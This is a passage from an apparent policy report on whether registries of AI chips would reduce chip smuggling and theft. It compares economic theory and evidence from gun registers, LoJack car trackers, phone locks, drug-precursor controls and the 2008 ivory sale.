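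Enforcement also raises prices. If p rises from 13% to 20% and the fine is 400, smugglers lose money at a resale price of 175, and some give up. Fewer chips reach the restricted country, so buyers there bid the price up, and at 225 smuggling breaks even again. How much smuggling the registry stops depends on how many buyers would pay 225. A well-funded AI laboratory might pay that, so the registry could mainly deprive the customers that the export controls were least intended to stop.

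### The restriction and the record

The price of 175 in these examples comes from a licensing rule that limits supply. If anyone could buy the chips anywhere, they would sell for about 100 in both countries and nobody would smuggle them. Keeping a record of the chips would not by itself create a price gap.

*National Trade Policies And Smuggling In Africa* (Golub and Mbaye, 2009) describes such a gap between Senegal and The Gambia, which Senegal almost entirely surrounds. The two countries' different trade policies have produced large price differences at the border. Official statistics show almost no trade between the countries because the figures omit large-scale smuggling. Shrinking a price gap weakens the incentive to smuggle. *Displacing corruption* finds that a programme of tariff cuts coincided with a 60% fall in bribes to customs officials for evading tariffs. The gain was partial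 because some officials turned to extorting payments instead, and the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%.

Chip smuggling under US export controls is therefore not evidence against registries. The controls restrict exports but are backed by very little record-keeping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either. Similarly, if smuggling rose after a government introduced a licence requirement and a registry in the same month, the licence requirement would be the more likely cause.

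### Lawful trade as cover

*A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973) began the formal study of how smuggling and lawful trade interact. It treats smuggling as a way to avoid a trade tax by taking on some extra real cost, such as a longer route. Suppose a good costs 100 abroad and carries a tariff of 75. If smuggling adds a constant 40 per unit, everybody smuggles and the good sells for 140. Lawful trade disappears because it would lose money at that price. If the extra cost per unit rises as smuggling grows, smugglers expand until the last unit costs them an extra 75, and lawful importers supply the rest at 175, which covers their costs.

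Between 1955 and 1964, rubber cost almost 37% more inside Indonesia than a trader could earn by exporting it lawfully, yet firms kept exporting it lawfully. In *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, Pitt (1979) argues that they needed the lawful exports as cover for smuggling, because a firm that bought a lot of rubber and declared hardly any exports would have attracted attention. Much of the smuggling took place at official ports, where firms understated the weight or grade of their goods or left them off the invoice.

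In Pitt's model, lawful trade is an input to smuggling, like a truck or a bribe. Suppose rubber sells for 100 abroad and the export tax is 30, so a lawful sale earns 70. If a firm must export one lawful unit for each unit it smuggles, and loses nothing on the way, it earns 170 on the two, or 85 per unit. Competition among such firms pushes the domestic price up to 85. The firm then covers its loss of 15 on each lawful unit with a profit of 15 on each smuggled one.

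The model extends to quotas, which are closer to chip licences than a tax is. Traders use up the whole quota lawfully and smuggle beyond it, using the lawful trade as cover. *Smuggling, trade, and price disparity* (Martin and Panagariya, 1984) made the risk explicit by letting the chance of detection depend on how much a firm trades lawfully, according to *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988). The later paper also examines why some firms smuggle while their competitors stay honest. In its model, firms with better contacts among suppliers and officials can smuggle more cheaply, and honest firms survive only where competition is limited.

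In many of these models, smuggling can benefit a country, or stricter enforcement can harm it, because economists count cheaper goods as a gain. That result doesn't apply to chip controls, which are meant to keep chips from certain buyers. But lawful trade can still hide smuggling, as it does in the models. Suppose a data centre company has diverted 500 chips and an inspector checks 20 at random. If the company is supposed to have 5,000 chips, the chance that the inspector finds all 20 in place is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If it is supposed to have 50,000, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The extra lawful chips hide the missing ones unless inspectors check far more chips at large sites.

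*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that companies with a strong record of compliance might earn exemptions from licensing, provided that they report every resale or relocation. This would reduce paperwork for honest companies, but a smuggler could trade lawfully for a few years to earn the exemption, then use it as cover. It would be safer to reward compliant companies with faster approvals while inspecting them as often as everyone else.

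### Displacement to other methods

The best evidence in this section on displacement in smuggling comes from the Philippines. In 1989 the government required inspections abroad for imports from nine Asian countries, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided the inspections by splitting their shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the exemption threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. Yang compared imports from those countries with imports from the rest of the world, which needed no inspection at the time.

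Importers made less use of small shipments, as the government intended, but they sent more goods through duty-free export processing zones. This shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total evasion stayed the same. This does not prove that evasion was unchanged, but it is still a poor result for the reform.

His explanation is based on fixed costs. Suppose a chip smuggler can use false end-user papers, which cost 30 per shipment, or a front company with a real data centre, which costs 1,000 to set up and then 20 per shipment. For 50 shipments, the papers cost 1,500 and the front company costs 2,000, so he uses the papers. If a registry makes false papers harder to pass off and their cost rises to 60 per shipment, the papers cost 3,000 and he sets up the front company. Each extra shipment then costs him 20 instead of the original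 30, so he has a reason to smuggle more than before. A smuggler with only ten shipments would pay 600 for papers or 1,200 for a front company, so he keeps using papers. If his profit per shipment was 45, it falls to 15, and he may well give up. The Philippine data fit this explanation, since displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes.

More encouragingly, Baumann and Friehe cite a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of many local crime-prevention projects, which found that displacement was the exception. Yang acknowledges that most earlier studies found little displacement, but argues that it can be large when enforcement covers just one of several methods. Chip registries are closer to the Philippine case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia,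 TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a registry would be quick to set up and would record a great many chips when they are new, but smugglers could still buy from small resellers.

### Protection that thieves cannot see

Whether protection prevents crime or just moves it also depends on what the thief can see. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compares iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. A burglar who sees the bars may go next door, so the owner benefits at his neighbour's expense. A burglar can't see the safe, so it doesn't send him next door and helps its owner only by limiting what he can take. But if many houses have safes, burglars learn that burglary generally pays badly, and some stop. Owners buy too few safes because each pays the full cost of his own but shares the deterrence with everyone else. *Measuring Positive Externalities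 from Unobservable Victim Precaution* studies hidden car trackers, which work on the same principle.

Suppose manufacturers hid trackers in one AI server out of ten. A thief who stole a pallet of 40 would have a 98.5% chance of taking at least one tracker. Even if a tracker led to an arrest only a third of the time, his chance of arrest would be about 33%, above the burglar's break-even 29%. If the tracked servers carried a label, he could leave them behind and take the rest.

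A voluntary registry with a public membership list would divert thieves the way window bars do, because they could look for companies that hadn't joined. A compulsory registry would leave no unregistered companies to target inside the country. Shavell notes that a precaution can't divert thieves to neighbours when everyone takes it. Thieves might still turn to older chips or other countries. Either kind of registry would deter more if inspectors kept secret which chips they would check next.

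### The record as a target

A thief also has to find something worth stealing. Suppose one warehouse in 50 holds AI chips and scouting a warehouse costs 2, so that finding the right one costs 100 on average. The burglar with preparation costs of 10, a resale price of 175 and a fine of 400 now breaks even when the probability of arrest, p, is 65/575, or about 11%. If somebody leaks the registry's addresses, he scouts only one warehouse and breaks even at 163/575, or about 28%. The registry would then have to make arrest two and a half times as likely to cancel out the leak.

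Baumann and Friehe show that visible protection can have a similar effect without any list. A camera outside a house makes burglary harder, but burglars may also take it as a sign that the house contains something valuable, and in their model the attraction can outweigh the protection. This may not happen often, because they report that richer households spend more on protection, yet the American survey figures they cite show 16.7 burglaries per thousand households with incomes of $75,000 or more, compared with 32.8 for those between $15,000 and $25,000. Richer households also tend to live in safer areas, which could explain some of the difference.

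The danger a registry poses to chips depends on what thieves already know. The Burlingame burglars struck within a day of a scheduled delivery, so they may have had good information without a registry. Large data centres are hard to hide, so publishing their addresses would probably help a thief very little. Delivery dates, warehouse contents and guard arrangements would help far more, and a registry can mostly function without them. For weights, the hard part of a thief's search is finding the developer with the weakest security, so the security descriptions that McKernon and colleagues would collect are the entries most worth protecting.

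### Predictions that would separate the two cases

The price of smuggled chips would help show how a registry affects smuggling, because its possible effects move the price in different directions. If the registry makes smuggling riskier, smugglers charge more and sell less. If it makes buyers wary of unlisted chips, they offer a lower price and smugglers also sell less. If false entries make smuggling easier, the price falls and sales rise.

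| Price of smuggled chips, relative to the lawful price elsewhere | Number of chips smuggled | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The registry has raised smugglers' risk |
| Lower | Lower | Buyers are avoiding chips that fail a check |
| Lower | Higher | Smugglers are using the registry to launder chips |
| Higher | Higher | Demand has grown, which says little about the registry |
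| Unchanged | Unchanged | The registry has had no effect |

Tightening or loosening export restrictions would also move the price, so the comparison needs a period in which the restrictions stayed the same. A rising mark-up on its own could mean either that the registry is working or that more people want chips.

If displacement is the main effect, smuggling should shift towards whatever the registry leaves out, and large smugglers should shift more than small ones. Becker observed that people in illegal trades prefer cash to cheques because cash leaves no record. Similarly, if a registry covers only new chips and smugglers take it seriously, they should pay more for an older, unregistered H100 than for an otherwise identical registered one. If the two sell for the same price, smugglers probably aren't worried about the registry.

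The theory of lawful cover predicts that the companies behind large diversions will have substantial real businesses. It also predicts that they will buy more chips lawfully if inspectors start to judge them by volume. If inspectors instead sample in proportion to each company's holdings, those extra purchases should stop.

If a registry leaked, researchers could test whether it gave thieves new targets. They could compare burglaries at the listed sites with burglaries at similar sites that weren't in the leak, before and after it happened. If thefts rise at the listed sites by more than they fall elsewhere, the registry has created new crime. If the rise and the fall are about equal, it has only shifted existing thefts to the listed sites.

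## Statistical studies of registered guns, vehicles, phones and chemicals

Researchers have measured how theft and diversion of other goods changed after governments or companies began to record, track or lock them. Their results are a better guide than theory to how large the effects might be. But governments usually introduce record-keeping together with permits, purchase limits or extra inspections, and most studies measure the combined effect.

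### Guns

A gun register records who bought each gun. A permit-to-purchase law requires an official to approve the buyer before the sale, so it is a form of licensing. When American police recover a gun from a crime, federal agents can use its serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer who first sold it.

Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Lisa Hepburn used these traces in a 2001 study of 25 US cities, *Relationship between licensing, registration, and other gun sales laws and the source state of crime guns*. In cities whose states required both licensing and registration, in-state dealers had sold an average of about 34% of the traced guns. The average was about 73% in cities with only one of the two rules and 84% in cities with neither.

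Criminals therefore seem to have had more trouble getting guns from local dealers where both rules applied. The drop from 73% to 34% is much larger than the drop from 84% to 73%, which suggests that the rules work better together, plausibly because a permit requirement stops known criminals from buying guns and registration discourages permit holders from buying guns for them. But the study can't isolate the effect of registration, since the middle group mixes cities that had only licensing with cities that had only registration. Only five cities had both rules, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

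A low share of local guns could also mean either that a city has fewer crime guns or that criminals have replaced local guns with guns from elsewhere. Suppose a city with neither rule has 100 crime guns, 84 local and 16 from other states. If the rules cut the local guns to 8 and the other 16 keep arriving, the local share falls to a third and the city has 76% fewer crime guns. But the share is also about a third if criminals replace every lost local gun and the city still has 100 crime guns, 34 local and 66 from elsewhere.

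Guns from other states do seem to replace some local ones. Webster, Vernick and Hepburn found that a smaller share of crime guns came from within the state in cities where more of the people nearby lived in a state without these rules. *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers* explains that because guns are light and easy to carry, economic geography predicts they will flow from states with few restrictions to states with many. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* counted such flows from 2010 to 2017. In 2017 California had 106 gun laws, the most of any state, and received at least 100 crime guns from each of 22 other states. Texas supplied at least 100 crime guns to each of 15 states. But California and Texas have the largest populations, so they would probably be near the top of these counts whatever their laws.

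Researchers could learn more about registration by separating it from the rules that accompany it. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* has separate categories for permits, sellers' records and bans on buying a handgun for somebody else. But states with one strict gun law tend to have several, so few states require records without also having other strict gun laws.

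In *Effects of state-level firearm seller accountability policies on firearm trafficking* (2009), Webster, Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli compared how common it was in more than 50 cities for police to recover a gun soon after its sale from somebody other than the buyer. This was less common in states that closely regulated and supervised dealers, and in states that regulated private sales. The finding fits the economic argument that a record deters people mainly when somebody inspects it. But the study compared different places at one time, and states that supervise dealers closely may also police trafficking better.

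Most crime guns do not seem to come directly from theft. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, finds that owners had reported only 6–8% of recovered crime guns as stolen. The true share must be higher, because some owners never report thefts. But even if it were three times as high, a list of stolen guns would miss about four in five crime guns. Sales records could help with more of them, because they give police the name of the last lawful buyer.

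The California study also found a rise in privately made guns, which people assemble from parts. These guns often have no serial number, so a register based on serial numbers can't cover them. They were especially common in San Francisco, where, according to the study, the sale and transfer of guns is prohibited. Chip smugglers have no equivalent, because individuals can't make an H100 themselves.

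The think tank RAND spent a decade reviewing the evidence on American gun laws. In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), RAND rated the evidence on recording sales and registering guns as inconclusive, and found no studies of adequate quality on laws that require owners to report lost or stolen guns. An inconclusive rating means that the research does not show whether registration works or fails.

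The final edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND's announcement of it (2026) reported greater confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but did not mention registration. RAND rates even the evidence on permits as only "limited", according to a summary by We Are The Mighty, a military news site. The case for licensing guns is therefore somewhat stronger than the case for registering them, though neither is strong. RAND's reviews also mainly cover deaths and violent crime. A register could reduce trafficking without visibly affecting homicides, because the United States already has so many guns.

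### Trackers in cars

Cars are already registered and carry serial numbers almost everywhere, so studies of car trackers show what a locating device adds to an existing record. They are relevant to the Chip Security Act because it would combine location checks with an optional record of chips.

The best-known tracker is LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in the car. The company switches it on remotely when the owner reports a theft. In the United States, thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. The Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt study mentioned earlier examined LoJack's spread across American cities. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

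Some of these falls may have had other causes, such as changes in policing. But Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, so a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation. They also estimated that owners who installed LoJack received less than a tenth of the total benefit, while the rest went to other people whose cars thieves left alone. Shavell's argument about hidden safes predicts this pattern.

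A more detailed test comes from Mexico, where Ford began fitting LoJack trackers to new Windstar minivans sold in the state of Jalisco in 2001. The programme grew to nine models in four states, and dealers advertised which models had the tracker, so thieves could identify them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to measure the effect. Ford included the device automatically and charged the same price throughout the country, so the protected cars did not belong only to people unusually worried about theft.

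Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52%, from an average of 42 to 64, so thefts displaced to other states offset about 18% of the reduction. Most of the displacement was to nearby states. The risk of theft rose by 156% within 320 kilometres, with no statistically significant change farther away.

The 48% estimate changed fairly little when Gonzalez-Navarro varied his assumptions, and the lowest alternative was 41%. The estimate of a 52% rise is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 76%. The confidence intervals for both estimates may be too narrow, because only four states had the programme.

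He found no clear shift in thefts to other car models, and suggests that thieves were supplying a market for parts, where buyers need parts for a particular model. The evidence against such a shift is much weaker than the evidence for his main result. For other models in the four states, he estimates 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236, so the 95% interval runs from about 760 fewer thefts to 165 more. An increase of 165 would have more than cancelled out the 119 thefts that the trackers prevented.

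The movement of thefts between states also complicates any future test of a chip registry. Comparing a country that has a registry with a similar country that doesn't could exaggerate the benefit, as a comparison between states would have done in Mexico. Thefts of protected cars fell to 52% of their earlier level while thefts of the same models in other states rose to 152%, so the comparison would have shown a fall of 66% instead of 48%. Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group mainly with its own past, which avoids this error but relies on a good estimate of how thefts would have changed without the trackers. A study of chips could use distant places for comparison, as he did in one check, although distance matters less when a thief can send the goods by air.

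Partial coverage worked nearly as well as full coverage. After the first year, only 60% of owners paid the roughly $100 a year to keep the service, but thefts were still 44% lower in the second year, compared with 51% lower in the first. Thieves may not have known that some of the trackers had lapsed, but Gonzalez-Navarro notes that Ayres and Levitt estimated a 60% reduction in thefts even with trackers in only 2% of cars. If server thieves respond to trackers roughly as car thieves do, trackers in one server out of ten could be more than enough to deter many of them.

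The trackers also depended on someone collecting the car. Gonzalez-Navarro cites company figures showing that owners recovered 90% of stolen LoJack cars within 24 hours of reporting the theft, while Mexican owners in general recovered 48% of stolen cars. The company ran the tracking with local police, because only the police could repossess a car. American police could recover a stolen server in Texas the same way. If a location check shows that a server is in China, they can't retrieve it, and the check can only help identify whoever sent it there.

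### Phone blacklists and locks

Phone protections show why it matters whether a stolen item is only listed in a record or is made useless. Every mobile phone has an identifying number, the IMEI. Networks that use a shared blacklist of stolen phones' IMEIs refuse to connect those phones. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, prevents anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password, whichever network they use.

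American networks began blocking stolen phones through shared databases in late 2012. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves stole about 1.6 million phones from Americans in 2012, 3.1 million in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. The rise in 2013 suggests that the blacklist was not a strong deterrent, and the fall in 2014 fits the spread of locks. But these estimates come from surveys in years when many more people were buying smartphones, so they can't establish that the blacklist failed or that locks caused the fall.

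The New York attorney general's office published a more direct comparison in *Secure Our Smartphones Initiative* (2014). iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London in the six months after Activation Lock appeared, compared with the six months before. In New York City, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while all robberies fell by 10%. Robberies involving Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock at the time, rose by more than 40%.

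The comparison with Samsung makes it more likely that the lock had an effect, but also that some thieves switched brands. Samsung phones may have become more common over the same period, which would have raised the number stolen anyway. The office was also campaigning for locks on all phones, so it had a reason to present the figures favourably.

Exports weaken blacklists because a phone blocked in Britain can still connect in a country whose networks don't use the list. In October 2025 London's Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a network suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Apple's activation lock still works abroad, but it hasn't ended theft. Thieves can sell locked phones for parts or trick the owners into unlocking them, and London police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024, more than ten years after Apple introduced the lock.

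The Chip Security Act's record resembles a phone blacklist, because data centres abroad could ignore it. Foster's proposed licence check at start-up is closer to Activation Lock, and would be harder to avoid by exporting the chip. An AI chip is probably worth less in parts than a phone, since few workshops could reuse its processor or memory. But a buyer of thousands of chips can afford engineers to attack the lock, and needs only one method that works on all of them.

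### Records of chemical sales

Chemical diversion resembles chip smuggling more closely than car theft does, because drug makers often obtain their chemicals from lawful trade. The usual precursors for methamphetamine, meaning the chemicals that become part of the finished drug, are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines. Making them takes a complex industrial process, so production is concentrated, as it is for advanced chips.

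In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies covering 37 interventions, mostly in the United States. They classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. Five of the ten rules for wholesale trade were effective, compared with seven of the 25 for retail trade. Both police closures of companies that were diverting chemicals were effective. These counts give a weak result the same weight as a strong one, and the reviewers declined to calculate an average effect because the rules and settings differed so much. But the counts suggest that controls work better near the source, where a few companies handle large quantities.

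Some of the best evidence for record-keeping comes from the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in 1989. It required American wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and let law enforcement examine the records. In the studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, the price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, and these effects lasted two to five years. The price of cocaine rose by 36% for one to two years. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine in California fell by 35%. Marijuana needs none of these chemicals, and its market showed no similar change, so a general crackdown on drugs is a less likely explanation.

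The effect still can't be attributed to record-keeping alone, because the same act required companies to notify the government before importing or exporting the chemicals and allowed the government to stop suspicious shipments. The act therefore combined registration with something close to licensing, like the Commerce Department's existing controls on chips.

A later rule had even larger and longer effects. In 2006 the US government extended its controls to sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers could use as a substitute for a chemical already on the list. The price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little recovery over the five to eight years that researchers followed. However, Mexico began using its army against drug traffickers in December 2006, which could explain part of the change. Giommoni and colleagues judged that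 seven of their 26 studies had a high risk of being skewed by unrelated events in this way.

### How quickly the methamphetamine market recovered

In mid-1995 US authorities closed a company that was diverting large amounts of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

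The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Removing one important supplier can therefore badly disrupt an illegal market, but other suppliers may replace it quickly. The 1995 result also provides little evidence about registration, because the authorities shut down a supplier instead of introducing a new record. At most, good sales records could help officials find such a supplier sooner.

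The later rules for pharmacies did include a record. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the precursors. They limited how much each customer could buy and required shops to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook of buyers. States introduced their rules in different months, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared changes in each state with changes in the rest of the country at the same time.

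Because of the rules, police discovered 36% fewer methamphetamine laboratories. The number fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for medium ones and 22% for the largest, though the last figure was not statistically significant. Methamphetamine production capacity in the states fell by about a quarter.

These figures may understate the fall, because the logbooks also helped police to find laboratories. Some departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly. If police found 36% fewer laboratories while detecting a 10% larger share of those that existed, the true fall was about 42%. A chip registry could similarly cause recorded smuggling to understate a fall, by helping investigators to detect more of it.

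The rules had no measurable effect on drug users. Estimated price changes ranged from a fall of $1.83 per gram to a rise of $2.89, compared with an average price of $49, and none was statistically significant. Positive drug tests at workplaces barely changed, and the confidence interval excludes a rise or fall of more than 10%. Tests in hospitals and arrests for drug offences also showed no clear change, though those estimates are less precise.

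Imports are the most likely explanation. Large laboratories in Mexico could supply the customers of the small American ones. Freylejer and Orr, cited by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that imports rose from around 60% of the market to 75–85% in the areas closest to the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. They estimated that this substitution prevented 62–83% of the price increase that the rules would otherwise have caused.

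Dobkin and colleagues can't tell how much the logbook contributed, because states usually introduced it along with the other rules and the study dates each package from its earliest rule. The logbook was mainly meant to stop people getting around the purchase limit by visiting several shops. It only partly worked, because methamphetamine producers organised groups of people who each bought a small, lawful amount. A chip smuggler could do much the same by dividing an order among several front companies.

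### An electronic record in Queensland

Queensland, Australia, came closer to testing the effect of a record on its own. In 2005 it introduced Project STOP, an electronic system in which pharmacies recorded pseudoephedrine sales. Unlike a paper logbook kept by one shop, a linked system can show that a customer has already bought the medicine elsewhere. A central register of chip customers would have the same advantage over the separate files that exporters keep now.

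Giommoni and colleagues report mixed results. The rate at which police detected drug laboratories fell slightly until July 2008, then rose sharply over the following year. Arrests for supplying drugs increased, while arrests for production and possession did not change. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment rose briefly after the system began, and the national version introduced in 2007 had no measurable effect on them.

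The rise in detected laboratories began at about the time Australia made it mandatory to report pseudoephedrine sales, in June 2008, so the system may have exposed more producers without deterring many of them. But the number of laboratories may also have grown for other reasons, and Queensland had tightened other rules on pseudoephedrine in 2006. The evidence shows that an electronic record doesn't reliably shrink a drug market, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

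Mississippi's experience suggests that requiring permission can achieve more than keeping a record. The state's 2005 rules for shops reduced seizures of methamphetamine laboratories by 63%. In 2010 it required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which is a form of licensing, and seizures fell by another 50–77%, depending on the study. Seizures showed no such fall in Oregon after it introduced prescriptions in 2006, perhaps because few laboratories remained there. The price of methamphetamine did not change, even in Mississippi.

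### What producers did next

American lawmakers spent almost two decades closing gaps in the precursor rules. The act that took effect in 1989 covered bulk powder but not processed forms such as tablets. Congress extended the controls to ephedrine tablets in 1993 and tightened the limits on other products in 1996, but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues explain that producers switched each time to whatever remained unregulated, and eventually to ordinary cold medicine. A chip registry with a minimum speed or order size would similarly encourage buyers to switch to slower chips or smaller orders.

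Tighter rules may also favour larger criminal organisations. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear change in arrests or poisonings after the Czech Republic restricted precursors in 2009. But it describes growing involvement by organised crime and foreign traffickers in a market that small producers had dominated. Yang's fixed-cost explanation would predict this shift.

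*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Producers then adapted and the benefits shrank, but people buying cold medicine still had to follow the rules. A chip registry could have the same problem if officials never reviewed it, though it would burden far fewer buyers, who spend far more per purchase.

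### Which findings apply best to chips

The wholesale chemical controls are probably the best guide to how a registry would affect chip diversion. Both cases involve a concentrated industry, large lawful sales and buyers who lie about how they will use the goods. The 1989 act suggests that records can matter when officials examine them and can stop a shipment. Chips may be easier to control because a laboratory that wants the fastest chips has very few alternatives, while a drug producer can often switch to another chemical or a supplier in another country.

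A temporary disruption would, however, do less damage to a chip buyer than to a drug market. Methamphetamine is used up quickly, so a shortage affects users almost at once, but a chip works for years. Suppose a Chinese company receives 1,000 smuggled chips a year and each lasts five years, so it normally has 5,000. If a registry stops deliveries for four months, which is how long the price of methamphetamine took to recover in 1995, the company receives about 330 fewer chips, or less than 7% of its total. A registry would need to stop deliveries for much longer to have a comparable effect.

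The car studies come next, and apply more to theft than to diversion. They have the clearest research design, and they measured the number of thefts, which is what a chip owner would care about. The exact percentages won't apply to chips, because car thieves steal from streets and driveways, while server thieves choose warehouses and trucks. But some car thefts moved to nearby states, which is a good reason to expect some chip thefts to move to neighbouring countries if only one country protects its chips. If the protection is visible, thieves who want a particular chip will probably look for the same model elsewhere.

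Phone locks could in principle be more relevant than either, because an AI chip is also a computer that can be locked so that it won't start. But the evidence is weak, consisting mostly of police figures over a few months, and the buyers differ. Someone who buys a stolen phone in a market has little chance of defeating the lock, while a company or government that buys thousands of stolen chips might manage it. The findings therefore support locking chips against ordinary thieves more than against smugglers with wealthy customers. They give much less support to a list of stolen chips that nobody abroad is required to check.

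Gun studies are useful mainly for showing the direction of trade between strict and lax jurisdictions. Guns are cheap, last for decades and pass between millions of private owners, so the size of the effects in these studies is a poor guide to the effects of registering chips. The pharmacy logbooks are the least useful comparison because they dealt with tiny purchases by members of the public, whereas a frontier developer can't train a model with a few chips from each of several shops.

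### Why weights are different

Almost none of these results apply to the theft of model weights. The search for a stolen car starts when its owner notices the theft and reports it, but a developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. Gun tracing also depends on each gun being one object with one history. An identifying number stored in a weights file would appear on every copy of the file, and a thief could try to remove it.

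A phone lock works because the handset checks with Apple before it can be set up again. A thief with an unencrypted copy of the weights can run them on his own computer, using software that makes no such check. Developers can protect the original weights from theft by encrypting them and allowing only approved chips to decrypt them, but this doesn't prevent the use of a copy that has already leaked unencrypted.

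The chemical studies are the closest comparison to AI, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and governments can control chips as they do chemicals. A chip registry might therefore make it harder for a thief to offer the model to millions of users, which takes many chips. But running one copy takes only a few, which the thief could rent or buy lawfully.

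## International permits and tracking for ivory, art and tobacco

Most of those registers covered goods and buyers inside one country. The United States would keep the record of exported AI chips, but another government would control the territory where they were located. Ivory, antiques and cigarettes pose the same problem, which governments have tried to address with export permits, identity cards for individual items and codes on every pack.

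### The ivory sale of 2008

In 1989 the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in African ivory. Governments in southern Africa still held tusks from elephants that had died naturally, and some economists argued that selling this stock would take customers away from poachers. CITES allowed a sale to Japan in 1999, but nobody could measure its effect because nobody had collected suitable data on poaching beforehand. CITES then set up monitoring sites across Africa and Asia. In July 2008 it approved China as a second buyer, and that autumn China bought 62 tons of ivory and Japan bought 45.

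In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) used the monitoring data to test whether poaching fell. Field workers at each site count the elephant carcasses they find and judge how many of the animals were killed illegally. The illegal share is a better measure than the number of poached elephants because a team that searches twice as hard should find about twice as many carcasses, both poached and not. The main analysis used 562 yearly observations from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013.

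The illegal share averaged 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from 2008 on. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Hsiang and Sekar fitted separate trend lines to the earlier and later years, then measured the gap between them at 2008. The gap was 0.13 (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.24).

A rise of 0.13 in the poached share of carcasses means a much larger percentage rise in poaching. Suppose field workers find 1,000 carcasses, 340 from poaching and 660 from natural deaths. If the poached share rises to 0.47 while natural deaths stay at 660, the number of poached carcasses rises to about 585, an increase of 72%. Hsiang and Sekar report 66%, because their sites had slightly fewer natural deaths in 2008. They also estimate from seizures that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by 71%, but treat this only as supporting evidence, since seizures also rise when customs officers search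 harder.

One explanation is that lawful ivory helped conceal poached ivory, much as lawful rubber exports helped conceal smuggling in Pitt's theory. China required a photo identity card for every lawful carving larger than a trinket. Hsiang and Sekar quote a 2012 account by the journalist Bryan Christy, who found that dealers sold carvings, kept the cards and used them for new carvings made from smuggled ivory. The photographs were tiny and many carvings looked alike, so one card could serve for several pieces, and dealers began to trade the cards.

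The other explanation is that the sale made ivory more respectable and so increased demand. This looks weaker because *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades* (McAlpine, 2023) reported that Chinese opinion moved against ivory after the sale. If the sale did increase poaching, cover for illegal ivory is the more likely reason, although a small group of keen buyers could have bought more while the public grew more hostile.

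International inspectors had approved China's system before the sale. China set up its registration and licensing scheme in 2004, and a CITES team called it "demonstrably effective" in 2005. On a further visit in March 2008, inspectors found no irregularities in Shanghai's stores of seized ivory or its tourist area. Inspectors can confirm on such visits that a country has cards and licences, but they are unlikely to catch a dealer who reuses a card.

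### The dispute over the estimate

CITES's technical advisers rejected Hsiang and Sekar's analysis in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They said that poaching began rising in 2006 and climbed steadily until 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, with no jump in 2008. They attributed the difference in results to Hsiang and Sekar's weighting, which gave a site with two carcasses as much influence as one with 200, even though a share based on two carcasses is much less reliable. The advisers also listed other possible causes of the rise, such as the financial crisis and a drop in shipping costs.

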